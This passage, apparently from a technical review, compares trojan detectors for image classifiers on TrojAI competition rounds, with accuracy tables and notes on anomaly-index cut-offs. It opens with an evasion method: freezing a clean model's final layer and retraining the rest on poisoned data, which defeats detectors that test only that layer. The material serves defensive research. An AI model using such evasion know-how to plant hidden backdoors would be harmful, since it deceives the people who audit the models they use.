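An attacker can avoid any test of the final layer by leaving that layer unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained a clean model, froze its final layer and retrained the rest on poisoned data. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of the trojaned models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, not much more than its false positive rates of 6.1% and 0%. Freezing the layer lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9, but the model was still dangerous.

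Freezing the whole head would defeat HTell. If the head is identical to a clean model's, random vectors fed to it produce identical outputs, and the two models get the same score. To detect such a trojan, a test has to involve the earlier layers, as Odyssey, MM-BD and TRODO do.

These detectors are usually called "data-free" because they need no images to inspect a model, but the researchers used hundreds of labelled models to set them up. In a trial without labelled models, Yu and colleagues compared the models in a collection with each other and flagged the outliers. With one trojaned model for each of six network designs on CIFAR-10, DFBScanner caught all six and wrongly flagged one of 126 clean models. Comparing models this way works for a website with many models of the same design, but not for a buyer with one model.

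### How detectors did on TrojAI's models

The people who designed the winning detector also made most of the collections above. The TrojAI models provide a more independent test. Competitors developed their detectors on labelled models, and NIST ran the submissions on other models that it kept private, so nobody could adjust a threshold to the test set.

The leaderboard scored detectors by the area under the ROC curve and by cross-entropy loss. Unlike the area under the curve, the loss also depends on how well calibrated the detector's probabilities are. A detector gives the probability q that each model is trojaned. The loss for that model is −log q if it is trojaned and −log(1 − q) if it is clean, and these losses are averaged over all models. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If a detector assigns 95% probability to the right answer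 on 99 models and 99% to the wrong answer on one, that one model accounts for almost half of the total loss.

On 10 June 2020, Cassandra led the round 0 leaderboard with a loss of 0.160 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.983. The next best team had a loss of 0.288 and an area of 0.956. Zhang and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 98.97% and a true positive rate of 96%. These rates would fit a test set in which Cassandra caught 96 of 100 trojaned models and wrongly flagged one clean model.

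Later rounds were harder. The table gives accuracy on the released models, about half of which are trojaned. The figures for Cassandra and Odyssey come from their own papers and the rest come from Mirzaei and colleagues, so small differences between rows mean little. K-Arm is a trigger reconstruction method that focuses its search on the most promising classes.

| Detector | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
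|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 92.5% | 92.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Odyssey | 85.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% | 61.1% | – | – |
| K-Arm | 91.3% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | – |
| ABS | 70.3% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 70.8% | 76.3% | – |
| MM-BD | 68.8% | 73.2% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| TRODO | 86.2% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 82.8% | 61.3% |

Rounds 0 and 1 have five classes per model. Round 2 has between 5 and 25, and adds photo filters and triggers for particular source classes. The models in round 3 were also adversarially trained. Odyssey did worst on round 3, partly because only five images per class were available to build the perturbation. Edraki and colleagues also suspect that adversarial training changes the decision boundary their test depends on.

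K-Arm was more accurate than TRODO on rounds 0, 1 and 3, although Mirzaei and colleagues say that TRODO beats earlier methods by a large margin. TRODO's clearer advantage on these models is speed. On round 2, it took 107 seconds per model, compared with 1,743 for K-Arm and more than 23,000 for Neural Cleanse. On round 11, TRODO's accuracy was 61.3%, which is closer to guessing than to its results on the researchers' own models.

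#### One detector, three sets of results

Three teams ran Neural Cleanse on the same early rounds and got different results:

| Team | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Edraki and colleagues | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Round 1 has 1,000 models, so chance is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. The teams probably used different search settings or cut-offs, and Zhang and colleagues say a good cut-off for the anomaly index is hard to find.

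This is especially difficult with only five classes. Suppose the patches for the five classes are 40, 44, 47, 52 and 20 pixels in size. The 20-pixel patch has an anomaly index of 4.0. If the first patch were 35 pixels instead of 40, that index would fall to 2.0, the usual cut-off. A slightly longer or shorter search for one clean class could change whether the test flags the model.

#### Ordinary mistakes and reference models

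The ordinary misclassification that caused many of TrojAI's false positives also affects tests based on errors and margins. If a clean model often confuses two similar signs, many images of those signs already lie close to the boundary between the two classes, and a small perturbation pushes them across. Odyssey counts those errors as if a trojan had caused them. Checking which wrong class the images end up in doesn't show whether a trojan is responsible, because errors from confusing two similar signs also go to one class.

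Subtracting the error rate of comparable clean models and comparing weights with theirs would both help in judging a model. TrojAI's labelled training models made such comparisons possible, which favours weight analysis and classifiers trained to detect trojans over trigger reconstruction. A defender with a single downloaded model can still search for a small patch that triggers it, but has no clean models to compare its weights with.
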